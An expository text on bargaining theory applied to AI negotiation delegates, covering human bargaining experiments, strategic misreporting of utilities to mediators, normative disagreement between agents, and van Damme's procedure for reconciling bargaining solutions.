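Settling on an estimate works best when the deal would still be acceptable under the highest plausible fallback. If side 2's fallback in the split of 100 could be 0 or 80, the average is 40 and the early deal is (30, 70). If side 2 already knows its fallback is 80, it will refuse. If neither side knows yet, side 2 may sign and later regret it, so the contract has to be binding.

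Waiting is inefficient, even though Side 2 is reluctant to settle early under the Nash solution. The average result of waiting, (59.8, 79.0), lies inside the quarter circle, so some early deals are better for both sides. The delegates can find one by using that average as the fallback when they negotiate an early settlement. The Nash solution then gives about (60.5, 79.6).

Estimating the probability that side 2 can get its alternative also lets side 2 exaggerate that probability. If the alternative is worth 60, every ten percentage points side 2 adds to the estimate raises its expected fallback by 6 and its share of the 100 units by 3. This is still less damaging than accepting the alternative as certain.

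Before verifying a fallback, a delegate can calculate the deal that each plausible value would produce. In the corner example, every fallback for side 2 between 0 and 50 leads to the same Nash deal, so the delegate doesn't need the exact value. More generally, if two fallbacks lead to the same Nash deal, so does any average of them. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution lacks this property, as Rachmilevitch shows with an example from Peters (1986). Suppose side 1 can get at most 100 and side 2 can get at most 100 − x₁/2, where x₁ is side 1's payoff. The fallbacks (0, 0) and (33.3, 50) both lead to (66.7, 66.7), but their average leads to (67.9, 66.0).

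Checking the other side's claimed fallback helps a delegate most when it would otherwise believe the claim. In the split of 100, where side 2's fallback is equally likely to be 0 or 60, checking raises side 1's average from 20 to 35. A delegate that could get (35, 65) without checking gains nothing on average from doing so. In the quarter circle under the Nash solution, side 1 does worse by checking, because it gets 61.8 from an early deal but averages 59.8 after learning the fallback. The delegate should still verify its own principal's fallback and refuse anything worse. Ordinary code is the best way to enforce this, because language-model negotiators sometimes accept deals worse than no deal.

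A conditional contract sets different terms for different fallbacks. For example, a supplier might promise a lower price if the buyer produces a written competing offer by Friday. When the sides agree on how likely each fallback is, such a contract can leave both worse off on average than a fixed deal would. In the quarter circle, terms that follow the egalitarian solution for each fallback average (52.4, 82.4), whereas a fixed deal gives (54.1, 84.1).

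Conditional terms become more attractive when the sides disagree about the probabilities. Suppose side 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that side 2's fallback will be 60, and side 2 thinks the chance is 80%. By their own estimates, the conditional terms are worth 63.4 to side 1 and 89.4 to side 2, so both prefer them to the fixed deal, which gives them 54.1 and 84.1. Side 2 also bears the loss if it is overconfident, because it gets the better terms only if its fallback turns out to be 60.

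This works only if both sides can check the evidence and neither can fake it. A buyer that can get a friendly firm to write a high offer will do so. If the buyer has to win a real offer instead, it may spend time and money on an alternative it never intends to use. A delegate can limit both problems by tying the terms to an event the other side can't control, such as the published result of a tender that has already closed to bids.

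## Which axioms human bargainers respect

Exaggerating a fallback helps a side only if the other side responds to fallbacks, and people respond to them less than most bargaining rules prescribe. People also depart from some axioms much more than from others. A delegate needs to know which ones to predict what a human counterpart will sign and to judge what its principal would accept as reasonable.

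### Hens, eggs and taxes

Navarro and Veszteg's *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (2020) tested seven axioms with 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. Two anonymous partners each owned an imaginary chicken farm and had five minutes to divide 150 hens between them. They could chat, make and withdraw proposals, and use an on-screen calculator that showed what each would earn from any division. Every egg earned its owner one euro cent in Paris or one yen in Tokyo. If the partners didn't agree, each kept a fixed number of hens that both knew in advance. Most participants played all 12 versions of the problem (treatments), with a new partner each time.

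Varying the number of eggs per hen tests scale invariance. If one side's hens lay two eggs instead of one, every division is worth twice as much to that side. This amounts to a change of unit, so under scale invariance the partners should divide the hens as before.

Taxes test IIA and individual monotonicity. In some treatments, one side loses 66% of everything it earns above a limit, which shrinks the set of possible payoffs above that limit. If the limit is higher than what the side would have earned without the tax, the tax removes only unchosen deals, so under IIA the agreement should not change. If the limit is lower, the old payoffs are no longer possible, and individual monotonicity requires that the taxed side not end up better off.

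The table shows eight of the treatments.

| Treatment | Eggs per hen (sides 1, 2) | Earnings without a deal | Tax | Earnings from an equal split of money | Deals with that split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 30, 30 | none | 75 each | 88% |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 30, 60 | none | 100 each | 64% |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 60, 120 | side 2, above 150 | 100 each | 44% |
| 4 | 2, 1 | 180, 30 | none | 100 each | 24% |
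| 5 | 1, 2 | 90, 60 | none | 100 each | 58% |
| 8 | 1, 2 | 30, 180 | side 1, above 45 | about 68 each | 0% |
| 10 | 2, 1 | 60, 90 | side 1, above 90 | 96 each | 13% |
| 12 | 1, 1 | 30, 30 | side 1, above 75 | 75 each | 93% |

Bargainers largely respected efficiency and symmetry. Pairs reached a deal in 86% of the negotiations, and 99% of those deals used all 150 hens. In treatment 1, where the two positions were identical, nearly everyone took 75 hens.

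Scale invariance failed. In treatment 2, where side 2's hens laid twice as many eggs, the usual deal moved from 75 hens each to 100 for side 1 and 50 for side 2, which earned each side 100. This division appeared in 39 of 51 deals in Tokyo and 20 of 41 in Paris. Only 15 of the 92 deals kept the equal division of hens. Navarro and Veszteg also ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant, and found that an extra egg per hen reduced the owner's share by about 16 hens.

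One comparison does little to separate scale invariance from a preference for equal money, because both predict nearly the same deal. When the fallbacks were 90 and 30 hens, doubling the eggs of the side with 30 did not significantly change the average deal, as scale invariance predicts. But the side with 90 most often got 100 hens before the change, and 100 is also the number that equalises money afterwards.

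The tax results supported IIA. Treatment 12 is treatment 1 plus a tax that starts just above the equal split, and 80 of the 86 deals still gave each side 75 hens. With the tax, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution shifts to 66 hens for the taxed side and 84 for the other, but no pair signed that deal.

The results on monotonicity were slightly mixed. Treatment 8 repeats treatment 4 with the sides swapped and adds a tax that starts below what the weaker side had usually earned. That side's earnings fell significantly in both cities. Treatment 10 changes treatment 5 in the same way, and the average deals differed significantly in Tokyo but not in Paris (p > 0.28). The Paris result does not violate individual monotonicity, which requires only that the taxed side not gain.

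To check whether the farm story had influenced people, Navarro and Veszteg repeated the experiment with 84 new volunteers, who divided tokens with varying exchange rates. The conclusions about all the axioms stayed the same.

### Deals worse than no deal

Fewer than half of the deals in treatments 3 and 4 gave both sides at least their fallback, as individual rationality requires. Nash and most of his successors treated this axiom as too obvious to test. In treatment 4, side 1 could have earned 180 by walking away, but in 20 of 82 deals it accepted 100 so that both sides earned the same.

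People agreed to an equal split of money less often when it cost the stronger side more. Equal splits made up 32% of deals in the two treatments where they cost the stronger side 17% of its fallback, and 19% in the two where they cost 44%. In treatment 8, an equal split would have cost 62%, and nobody agreed to one. The amounts were small, since 80 units were worth 80 cents in Paris, so people may be less generous when a salary or a house is at stake.

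The weaker side, which stood to gain from equality, was often the one demanding it. In more than half of the deals that left someone below their fallback, the weaker side had opened by proposing equal earnings and refused anything less. Such demands can also end the talks. When an equal split would have left one side below its fallback, the odds of reaching any deal were about 40% lower. In 64% of the failed negotiations, the stronger side had opened by proposing more money for itself than for its partner, while keeping both sides at or above their fallbacks.

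Navarro and Veszteg compared the deals with several bargaining solutions, including one called deal-me-out. Deal-me-out splits the money equally unless that would leave one side below its fallback, in which case that side gets exactly its fallback and the other gets the rest. The table shows how well five solutions fit the deals.

| Solution | Deals that match it exactly | Average distance from the actual deals, in hens |
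|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 45.5% | 20.6 |
| Deal-me-out | 43.0% | 11.7 |
| Nash | 27.7% | 17.3 |
| Egalitarian | 24.4% | 15.2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 12.7% | 17.3 |

The percentages overlap because some solutions select the same deal in several treatments. Equal money is the most common outcome, but it predicts the average deal poorly because the pairs that reject it in the unequal treatments often end up far from it. Deal-me-out predicts part of their shift away from equal money.

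The Nash solution may look better here than it should because Navarro and Veszteg set each tax limit at what the taxed side would earn in the Nash deal. A pair that stopped where the tax began would therefore match the Nash solution exactly. In treatment 10, 28 of 95 deals stopped there, more than twice as many as split the money equally.

Deal-me-out also rewards exaggerated fallbacks less than the Nash solution does. In the earlier split of 100 units, an invented offer worth 60 raises side 2's payoff from 50 to 80 under the Nash solution, but only to 60 under deal-me-out, where an invented offer worth 40 changes nothing. The drawback of deal-me-out is that a side with a real offer worth 60 gains nothing by making a deal.

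Other experiments confirm that fallbacks affect human bargaining less than the standard rules predict. When experimenters drew the fallbacks at random and told both sides what they were, participants responded about half as much as theory predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, show that risk aversion cannot explain this, but that a simple model in which people also care about the other side's payoff can. The weak response appeared in both early and late rounds and persisted when the experimenters moderately changed the stakes. In the hen experiment, adding a hen to one side's fallback increased what that side received by less than a tenth of a hen in most treatments, and by about 0.3 of a hen where the fallbacks ruled out equal earnings.

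### Why equal splits pass the tests

People who always split money equally satisfy IIA and individual monotonicity without thinking about lost options. If the equal split is still available after a tax, they choose it again. If the tax rules it out, the best remaining equal split gives both sides less, so the taxed side cannot gain. The support for the two axioms may therefore be a by-product of the same preference for equal money that makes scale invariance fail.

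This also explains how the hen experiment can support IIA even though the decoy experiments contradict it. Decoys had little effect when the list contained a well-paid equal split. With 150 hens to divide, partners could always equalise their earnings at least approximately. In the treatments that most clearly support IIA, an equal split was also fair by almost any standard, so pairs had little need to consider the other options when choosing.

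The hen experiment also cannot rule out small violations. Taxes that should have been irrelevant lowered the taxed side's earnings by an estimated 2.6 units, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 5.7 to a gain of 0.4. The two compromise decoys that worked best in the first decoy experiment shifted the favoured side's average by less than five points, and the hen experiment could have missed an effect that small. Every session also ran the treatments in the same order, so practice may have hidden some effects of the taxes or produced changes that look like tax effects.

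The test of monotonicity was easy to pass. A tax lowers what a side earns from the same hens, so bargainers would have violated the axiom only if the untaxed side had given up enough extra hens to leave the taxed side better off than it was without the tax. Even the Nash solution, which violates individual monotonicity in other problems, passes this test. It gives the taxed side 45 in both treatments 4 and 8, and 90 in both treatments 5 and 10.

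Strong monotonicity, under which neither side can gain when the option set shrinks, fits the results less well. In the regression, the tax in treatments 8 and 10 is associated with a gain of about 10 units for the untaxed side and a loss of about 11 for the taxed side. An equal split would have lowered both sides' earnings, and many pairs seem instead to have treated the tax as a reason to favour the side that didn't pay it.

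### Money, poker chips and lottery tickets

In *Two-Person Bargaining* (1974), Nydegger and Owen seated 30 pairs of male students face to face and gave each pair one of three problems. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all of them split it evenly. Another ten divided a dollar with one person limited to 60 cents, and they all split it evenly too, as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would have given the limited person 37.5 cents.

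The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth two cents each to one person and one cent each to the other. Scale invariance requires 30 chips each, which would have paid them 60 and 30 cents. Instead, all ten pairs chose 20 and 40 chips, so that both people earned 40 cents.

Nydegger and Owen attributed these results to a norm of fairness between strangers. They also described a case where IIA might fail. Suppose two diners must order the same dish, and one prefers steak while the other prefers roast beef. If the restaurant adds shrimp, which the steak-lover ranks last and the other diner ranks first, roast beef becomes the natural compromise. The decoy experiments later found this compromise effect. Nydegger and Owen's 60-cent limit could not reveal it because each pair already had an obvious compromise.

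Money is an imperfect measure of utility, because some people are more averse to risk than others. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe how their 1979 experiment dealt with this. Players divided 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a 1% chance of winning a personal prize. If a player cares only about winning the prize, 40 tickets have a utility of 0.4 on a scale where no prize is 0 and the prize is 1, however averse to risk the player is. Changing the prize then changes only the unit in which the player's utility is measured.

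In one game the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. Scale invariance and symmetry require 50 tickets each, whereas equal expected earnings require 75 for the player with the smaller prize. The result depended on what the players knew:

- When both knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 67 tickets on average.
- When each knew only their own prize, that player got about 49.

This seemed to show that people respect scale invariance when they cannot compare earnings, but Roth and Malouf's next experiment ruled that out. In some of its games, players divided chips under the limit x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 150, so player 1 could gain two chips for each one player 2 gave up. If players would split 100 chips equally in an ordinary division, scale invariance implies that they should get 75 and 37.5 chips in this game. Pairs who knew only the value of their own chips still divided the chips almost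 equally. They could not compare money, so they seem to have compared the number of chips, which both could see.

The chip experiment also offers better evidence for IIA than the ten identical splits in 1974. With full information and chips worth three times as much to player 2, deals varied widely between an equal split of the chips and an equal split of the money. Limiting player 2 to 60 chips still made no significant difference to the deals. But the limit left both equal splits available and removed only deals that were far from either.

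In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) separated the effects of what each bargainer knew when one player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5. The deal depended mainly on whether the player with the $5 prize knew both prizes. This makes sense because that player gains from demanding equal expected earnings. More negotiations failed when the players were unsure what their partners knew.

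People do not always insist on equality. Roth and Malouf tested a game in which player 1 could get up to 60 tickets and player 2 up to 30, and neither player's tickets reduced the other's. The egalitarian solution gives 30 to each and wastes the rest, but 17 of 19 pairs chose (60, 30). Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2015) likewise found that people avoid an equal contract when another would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Many pairs also gave up an efficient equal contract for an unequal one with a larger total. The hen experiment could not show this tradeoff as clearly because participants chose from a continuous range of divisions instead of a few contracts.

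### What people are bargaining over

All these experiments measure payoffs in money, chips or chances of a prize, but scale invariance concerns utility. If people dislike earning less than their partner, doubling the partner's payoff changes how they feel about each division as well as the unit of measurement.

In treatment 2 of the hen experiment, side 1's hens lay one egg each. If side 1 gets h hens, it earns h and side 2 earns 300 − 2h. Without a deal, side 1 earns 30 and side 2 earns 60. If both sides care only about their own money, the Nash product is (h − 30)(240 − 2h), which is largest at h = 75.

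If each side also loses one unit of utility for every unit it earns less than the other, side 1's utility for h up to 100 is h − (300 − 3h), or 4h − 300, and its utility without a deal is zero. The product is then (4h − 300)(240 − 2h), which is largest at h = 97.5. The Nash solution therefore predicts almost exactly the usual deal of 100 and 50 hens, and rescaling either side's utility would not change that prediction.

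A scale-invariant rule can therefore produce nearly equal earnings if the utilities include a concern for fairness. Because nobody has measured such utilities, the experiments reject scale invariance only for people who care solely about their own payoffs. Navarro and Veszteg's *On welfarism and scale invariance* (2025) returns to this question with an experiment that varied both the bargaining problem and what the sides knew about each other. It tests whether abstract utilities guide bargaining and states selfishness as a separate assumption.

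Another explanation is that people propose equal splits because they expect others to insist on them. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, tested this with 30 players who had prizes of either $40 or $10. Each played 25 rounds of a short bargaining game over lottery tickets. In the first 15 rounds, two groups played against a computer without knowing it. The computer was programmed to steer one group towards an equal split of the tickets and the other towards a 20 to 80 split, which equalised expected earnings. Players in a control group played each other from the start.

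People in all three groups then played ten rounds against others in their own group, who could see how they had behaved in the last five training rounds.

| Group | Average tickets for the $40 player | Average tickets for the $10 player |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on equal tickets | 49.7 | 50.2 |
| Control | 43.2 | 55.7 |
| Trained on equal expected earnings | 27.3 | 69.5 |

These averages exclude failed negotiations. The differences did not change significantly over the ten rounds, although all the groups faced the same game. Displaying past behaviour probably helped each norm persist. Even so, a fixed taste for fairness could hardly explain why 15 rounds with a computer led one group to equal tickets and another to nearly equal money.

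### Should a delegate follow the axioms or its principal's habits?

One reason for a delegate to follow human bargaining habits is that it acts on its principal's authority. If she would give up some money to avoid an unequal deal, a delegate that ignores this is pursuing the wrong goal. Human counterparts have similar habits. In treatment 2, the Nash deal gives the principal 150 units and the other person 75, and the evidence suggests that many people would rather risk getting nothing than accept the smaller share. An equal split is also easy to explain, which helps the principal decide whether to approve it.

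Agents have good reasons not to copy human habits wholesale, though. These habits depend on what people see, so a counterpart could change the deal by revealing one figure and hiding another. They also include expectations about other people, which may be wrong when the counterpart is another AI agent. They can also lose the principal money: a delegate that imitated the participants in treatment 4 would sometimes give up 80 of the 180 units its principal could have had without a deal. Someone may willingly accept that loss in a five-minute game for cents but be furious if her agent did the same with her salary.

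Axioms such as IIA and scale invariance protect against some kinds of manipulation. But they do not determine what the principal values, and applying the Nash solution to money alone assumes that she doesn't care about fairness. A rule's protection against manipulation also doesn't help if the other side rejects every deal the rule selects.

It is better to put the principal's concern for fairness into her utilities and then apply a rule with the protections she needs. The delegate could ask her how much she would give up for an equal split, and whether that depends on who the other person is. It should treat her fallback as a firm limit unless she explicitly allows an exception, since people's willingness to go below theirs varied greatly with the cost. Deal-me-out is a more useful starting point than the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for predicting a human counterpart, at least when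 both sides can see the money at stake.

A delegate also influences which norm applies, because it decides what to disclose. Suppose a contract would earn the delegate's principal three times what it would earn the other side. If the delegate reveals this, a human counterpart may demand equal earnings. If it keeps the figure private, an equal division of the visible item is more likely. When the other side stands to earn more, the delegate benefits from disclosure and should ask about the other side's earnings early. Withholding a figure is different from lying about it, but a principal who cares about fairness may want a say in either.

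## Misreported preferences and delegates that follow different rules

Two delegates could avoid haggling by reporting their principals' utilities to a mediator, such as a program that applies an agreed bargaining solution. The mediator sees only the reports, so a delegate can try to improve the deal by lying. A written offer may expose a lie about its principal's fallback, but no document shows how much risk she would accept or how much more she values one good than another.

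### Hiding risk aversion

Suppose the mediator uses the Nash solution to divide €100, and both sides get nothing if they don't agree. Side 1 has square-root utility and side 2 has linear utility, so truthful reports give side 1 €33.33. If side 1 reports linear utility instead, the mediator sees two identical sides and gives it €50. The table shows side 1's share for each pair of reports.

| Side 1 reports | Side 2 reports linear utility | Side 2 reports square-root utility |
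|---|---|---|
| Linear utility | €50 | €66.67 |
| Square-root utility | €33.33 | €50 |

Side 1 does better with the linear report in both columns, and the same reasoning applies to side 2. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) shows that this holds whenever the Nash solution divides a single good and the mediator accepts only utility functions that never curve upwards. Each side does best to report linear utility, whatever the other side reports, so each gets half.

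At the Nash deal, moving a euro from one side to the other raises one reported utility by about the same percentage as it lowers the other. If someone with linear utility already has €x, another euro raises their utility by a fraction 1/x. A risk-averse person's utility rises by a smaller fraction, because the earlier euros were worth more to them than the next one. Reporting linear utility therefore makes the percentage gain from each further euro look as large as the mediator's limits allow.

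The same lie works under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, raising side 1's share from €38.20 to €50. Under the relative utilitarian solution, a side gains instead by slightly understating its best payoff, as with the false limits discussed earlier. But either side can guarantee itself half by claiming to have no use for more than €50. Each of its first 50 euros then adds 1/50 to the total, and no report by the other side can make any euro beyond that side's own first 50 add as much.

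Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, questions the limit on reports, because a side willing to lie has no reason to stop at linear utility and could claim to enjoy risk. Gómez allows such claims and assumes that if the two reports produce an option set that is not convex, a coin toss decides who gets everything. Many outcomes are then stable, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own report. In the example, side 1 can end up with anything from €25 to €50. Side 1 values the coin toss the same as a certain €25, and side 2 values it the same as a certain €50, so neither accepts less.

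The order of reports now matters. Side 2 can secure €75 if it commits to its report first, and side 1 can secure €50 if it commits first. A mediator can remove the advantage of committing first by accepting only risk-averse or linear reports, but both sides will then report linear utility, so the mediator learns nothing about their actual attitudes to risk.

### Several goods and an imaginary market

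When there are several goods, a delegate can also lie about which ones its principal prefers. No single lie is then best against every report the other side might make. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, therefore looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of reports such that neither side can gain by changing its own. This is a different concept from the Nash solution.

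Sobel relates the results of mutual lying to a hypothetical market in which both sides have the same income. Each good has a price, each side buys the bundle it truly likes best, and the purchases use up exactly what is available. Sobel proves that this market's outcome is also an equilibrium outcome of the reporting game for a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

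Suppose two sides divide goods A and B, which they can split in any proportion. A is worth 8 to side 1 and 5 to side 2, and B is worth 4 to side 1 and 7 to side 2. If each good costs 1 and each side has an income of 1, side 1 buys A and side 2 buys B, which gives payoffs of (8, 7).

To reach this outcome through the mediator, both sides report that A and B are equally valuable. Every rule in Sobel's class gives each side at least half of the total value it reports. Since side 2 reports equal values, it must get at least one good's worth in total, such as all of B or half of each. Side 1 can then get at most one good's worth, the same amount it could buy in the market, and its best choice is A. The same argument applies to side 2. Identical reports leave many divisions tied, so in Sobel's game the sides also submit instructions for breaking ties.

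| Reports | True payoffs under Nash | True payoffs under Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | (8, 7) | (7.4, 7.4) |
| Both report that A and B are equally valuable | (8, 7) | (8, 7) |
| Both report side 1's true ratio, 8 to 4 | (6, 8.25) | (6, 8.25) |
| Both report side 2's true ratio, 5 to 7 | (8.6, 6) | (8.6, 6) |

The last three rows are all equilibria, each corresponding to different market prices. Several sets of prices work because nobody can buy more of a good than exists. Once the sides lie in this way, the outcome depends on whose preferences the reports imitate, not on which of the two rules the mediator uses. In the last two rows, one side tells the truth and the other copies its preferences, and the truthful side gets only half of what both goods together are worth to it. A delegate therefore has good reason to keep its principal's relative values private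 until the other side has committed to a report.

*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends the market result to sides that start with their own goods, so each side's income is the value of what it owns. For two sides, the equilibria in which both report linear utilities produce exactly the market outcomes under every efficient and individually rational rule. A planner could steer the sides towards a market outcome by accepting only linear reports. Kıbrıs also warns that lying can lead to deals that are inefficient by the sides' true preferences. *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* (Sobel) shows that the equal-income market outcomes are also equilibrium outcomes under the relative utilitarian solution.

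### Which axioms limit the gain from lying

Under scale invariance, a side gains nothing from the simplest lie, multiplying all its utilities by the same number, but it can still misreport its attitude to risk or the relative value it places on two goods.

Under a risk-sensitive rule, a side dividing a single good can gain by misreporting only if it appears less risk-averse than it is, so the mediator can expect misreports to understate risk aversion. But the axiom does not limit how much the side gains.

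Midpoint dominance, which Sobel's argument relies on, is a more useful protection. It guarantees each side at least half of its largest possible utility gain. The rule calculates this minimum from the side's own report, so a truthful side gets at least half of its true maximum gain whatever the other side reports. In the split of €100, the minimum is €50 for someone with linear utility and €25 for someone with square-root utility.

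Gómez gives a short proof that the Nash solution satisfies midpoint dominance. A straight line through the Nash deal separates the option set from the deals with a higher product. This line meets each axis at twice that side's Nash payoff, so each side gets at least half of the most it could have got. The relative utilitarian solution doesn't guarantee this. In the supplier-buyer example, it gives the buyer 20 out of a possible 60.

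IIA and the monotonicity axioms do little to prevent gains from misreported preferences, because a false utility function, like a mistaken one, changes the position of nearly every deal on the graph. The Nash solution satisfies IIA and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies individual monotonicity, but a false claim of linear utility gets side 1 €50 under both.

### Mediating the choice of delegates

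A mediator can also intervene before any delegate makes a report or an offer. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that choosing a delegate is itself a game, because how well one delegate does depends on which delegate it meets. They want a mediator, such as the platform hosting the negotiation, to influence which models, prompts and tools the principals choose.

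In one example, two principals each choose between a strong, costly model and a cheap one, and principal 2 can add a tool that looks up market prices, which strengthens its bargaining position. In equilibrium, both choose the cheap model, principal 2 adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. With strong models and no tool, principal 1 would get 3.91 and principal 2 would get 4.23, but each could then gain by changing its own choice.

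If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models and the payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but principal 2 loses slightly. Madmon and Tennenholtz reply to this kind of objection that a mediator can require that nobody end up worse off, but the ban would not meet that requirement.

They also use data from bargaining games between 13 language models, all now several generations old. If the principals choose freely, one picks Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Limiting both to Google's Gemini models other than Gemini 1.5 Flash raises the sum of their payoffs by about 11%. In another scheme, the platform recommends a pair of models and gives principals vouchers if both follow it. This raises the sum by about 30%, or about 20% after subtracting the cost of the vouchers.

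These gains depend on which models are on the list. If Gemini 1.5 Flash stays on it, there is a second equilibrium in which both principals choose that model and the total payoff is lower than with no restriction. Summing payoffs also assumes a common unit, which creates problems of manipulation. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a mediator could maximise the product of the payoffs instead.

Delegates can also fail to work together because they use different formats. Suppose one principal prefers that the delegates negotiate in ordinary language and the other prefers a structured format. The principals get 5 and 3 if both delegates use the first principal's preferred format, 3 and 5 if both use the second's, and −2 each if the formats differ. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, where each principal chooses a format at random, the expected total is only 11/6, compared with 8 when the formats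 match. A mediator can toss a coin and recommend the same format to both, which gives each an average of 4. Neither gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it.

### Reasonable rules that lead to no deal

Delegates can fail to match in the same way when they follow different ideas of fairness. If the supplier's delegate insists on the relative utilitarian contract and the buyer's on the egalitarian one, the supplier demands 80 and the buyer 40. Together these demands require 80 + 2 × 40 = 160, which exceeds the budget of 120. Unless one delegate gives way, both principals get nothing, even though neither delegate is lying or trying to cheat.

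Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call this normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. In their example, two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the payoffs are (4, 1). If both choose S, they are (2, 2), and if the choices differ, both players get nothing. Maximising the sum of payoffs favours B, and maximising the smaller payoff favours S. Choosing between B and S by a coin toss that both players can see gives (3, 1.5) on average, which has the highest product. If one player maximises the sum and the other maximises the smaller payoff, both get nothing in every round.

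Some demands are harder to defend. If the two efficient outcomes were (15, 10) and (1, 11), no rule that treats the players alike would choose (1, 11), which has a lower total, more inequality and a smaller minimum. Ruling out such demands still leaves several that are reasonable.

Stastny and colleagues trained artificial agents in four simulated games, then paired agents from separate training runs. Two of the games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two were the repeated B-or-S game and a game in which players collect coins on a grid. In the coin game, the players earn the largest total by always collecting coins that need both of them, but those coins benefit one player more. A fairer arrangement lets the other player sometimes take a coin alone.

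Some agents used a method that maximises a chosen measure of welfare and punishes a partner that stops cooperating. Others used LOLA, a learning method that accounts for how the opponent learns and needs no explicit measure of welfare. To avoid favouring one idea of fairness, Stastny and colleagues gave a pair the maximum score if its result was best by at least one of the welfare measures in use.

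Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the games with one obvious solution. In the other two games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they pursued the same welfare measure, and much worse if they pursued different ones. LOLA agents also did worse with separately trained partners in the B-or-S game. Nobody had given them a norm, but separate training runs had settled on different outcomes. In the coin game, some agents mistook a partner's attempt to equalise payoffs for cheating and punished it.

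Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a set of acceptable welfare measures instead of one. Such an agent first checks whether its partner is following a different measure. If so, it picks again at random from its own set, and it punishes only behaviour that no accepted measure explains. In the B-or-S game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no measure in common.

The drawback of this flexibility is that an agent that accepts both principles will follow the only one its partner accepts. In the B-or-S game, a flexible player 1 gets 2 instead of 4 against a partner that insists on equality. That is still better than getting nothing, but it gives every principal a reason to shorten its own delegate's list of accepted principles and hope that the other side's stays long. If both do this, their delegates again have no principle in common.

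The agents in these experiments knew each other's payoffs and could not discuss fairness. Delegates built on language models can talk, which should make some disagreements easier to settle, but they will know less about each other's payoffs. How much delegates conflict also depends on which rules they follow. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* measures how far apart the deals chosen by different rules are. It finds the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions fairly close, but identifies cases where the utilitarian solution is problematic.

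### Van Damme's procedure

Instead of asking one delegate to give up its rule, a platform can specify what happens when the rules conflict. Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, proposed a procedure with the following steps:

1. Each side names a bargaining solution.
2. Each side demands the payoff that its own solution gives it.
3. If the two solutions select different deals, the procedure removes every deal that gives a side more than it demanded.
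4. Both sides apply the solutions they named to the remaining deals, and the process repeats.

Suppose the supplier names the Nash solution and the buyer names the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

| Round | Largest payoffs still allowed | Nash deal | Kalai-Smorodinsky deal | Demands (supplier, buyer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 and 60 | (60, 30) | (48, 36) | 60 and 36 |
| 2 | 60 and 36 | (60, 30) | (54.5, 32.7) | 60 and 32.7 |
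| 3 | 60 and 32.7 | (60, 30) | (57.4, 31.3) | 60 and 31.3 |
| 4 | 60 and 31.3 | (60, 30) | (58.7, 30.6) | 60 and 30.6 |

The supplier's demand never changes, because each cut removes only deals that the Nash solution did not select, and the Nash solution satisfies IIA. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each cut in the buyer's best payoff lowers the buyer's demand again. The gap roughly halves in each round, and the process approaches (60, 30).

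The final deals for all four combinations show why the supplier would name the Nash solution.

| Supplier names | Buyer names Nash | Buyer names Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (60, 30) | (60, 30) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (48, 30) | (48, 36) |

The supplier gets 60 by naming Nash and 48 otherwise. The buyer would prefer both to name Kalai-Smorodinsky, but cannot get more than 30 once the supplier names Nash. Van Damme proves that the Nash solution is the only one that both sides can name in equilibrium in every bargaining problem. This is a strategic argument for IIA. A delegate whose rule violates the axiom can get a worse deal whenever someone removes deals that it was not going to choose.

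In its theorem, *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* lets the sides name only solutions that satisfy efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and risk sensitivity. Suppose instead that the buyer could name the egalitarian solution, which is not scale-invariant. The supplier names the Nash solution and demands 60, while the buyer demands 40. After the first cut, both solutions still select the same deals because both satisfy IIA, so the demands stay at 60 and 40 and the procedure never reaches a deal.

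If a deadlock counts as no deal, it can also be an equilibrium for both sides to name the egalitarian solution, which gives them (40, 40). A supplier that switched to Nash would cause a deadlock, and one that switched to Kalai-Smorodinsky would gradually end up back at 40. So when the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions are all available, the procedure has equilibria at both (60, 30) and (40, 40), and the sides again disagree about which to use.

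Dropping symmetry causes a similar problem. The supplier could name a weighted Nash solution that gives it 80, while the buyer demands 30 under the ordinary Nash solution. Both solutions satisfy IIA, so neither side would give way. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) presents a different game that also supports the Nash solution, but lets the sides name any solution instead of choosing from a restricted menu. It works for any number of parties.

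Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, objects that the procedure can end in an inefficient deal when the supplier names Kalai-Smorodinsky and the buyer names Nash. The supplier demands only 48 and the buyer only 30, so the procedure removes every better deal and stops at (48, 30), although the supplier could have had 60 without leaving the buyer with less. Naeve-Steinweg answers this objection with a modified procedure that is efficient and leads to the same conclusions about the Nash solution.

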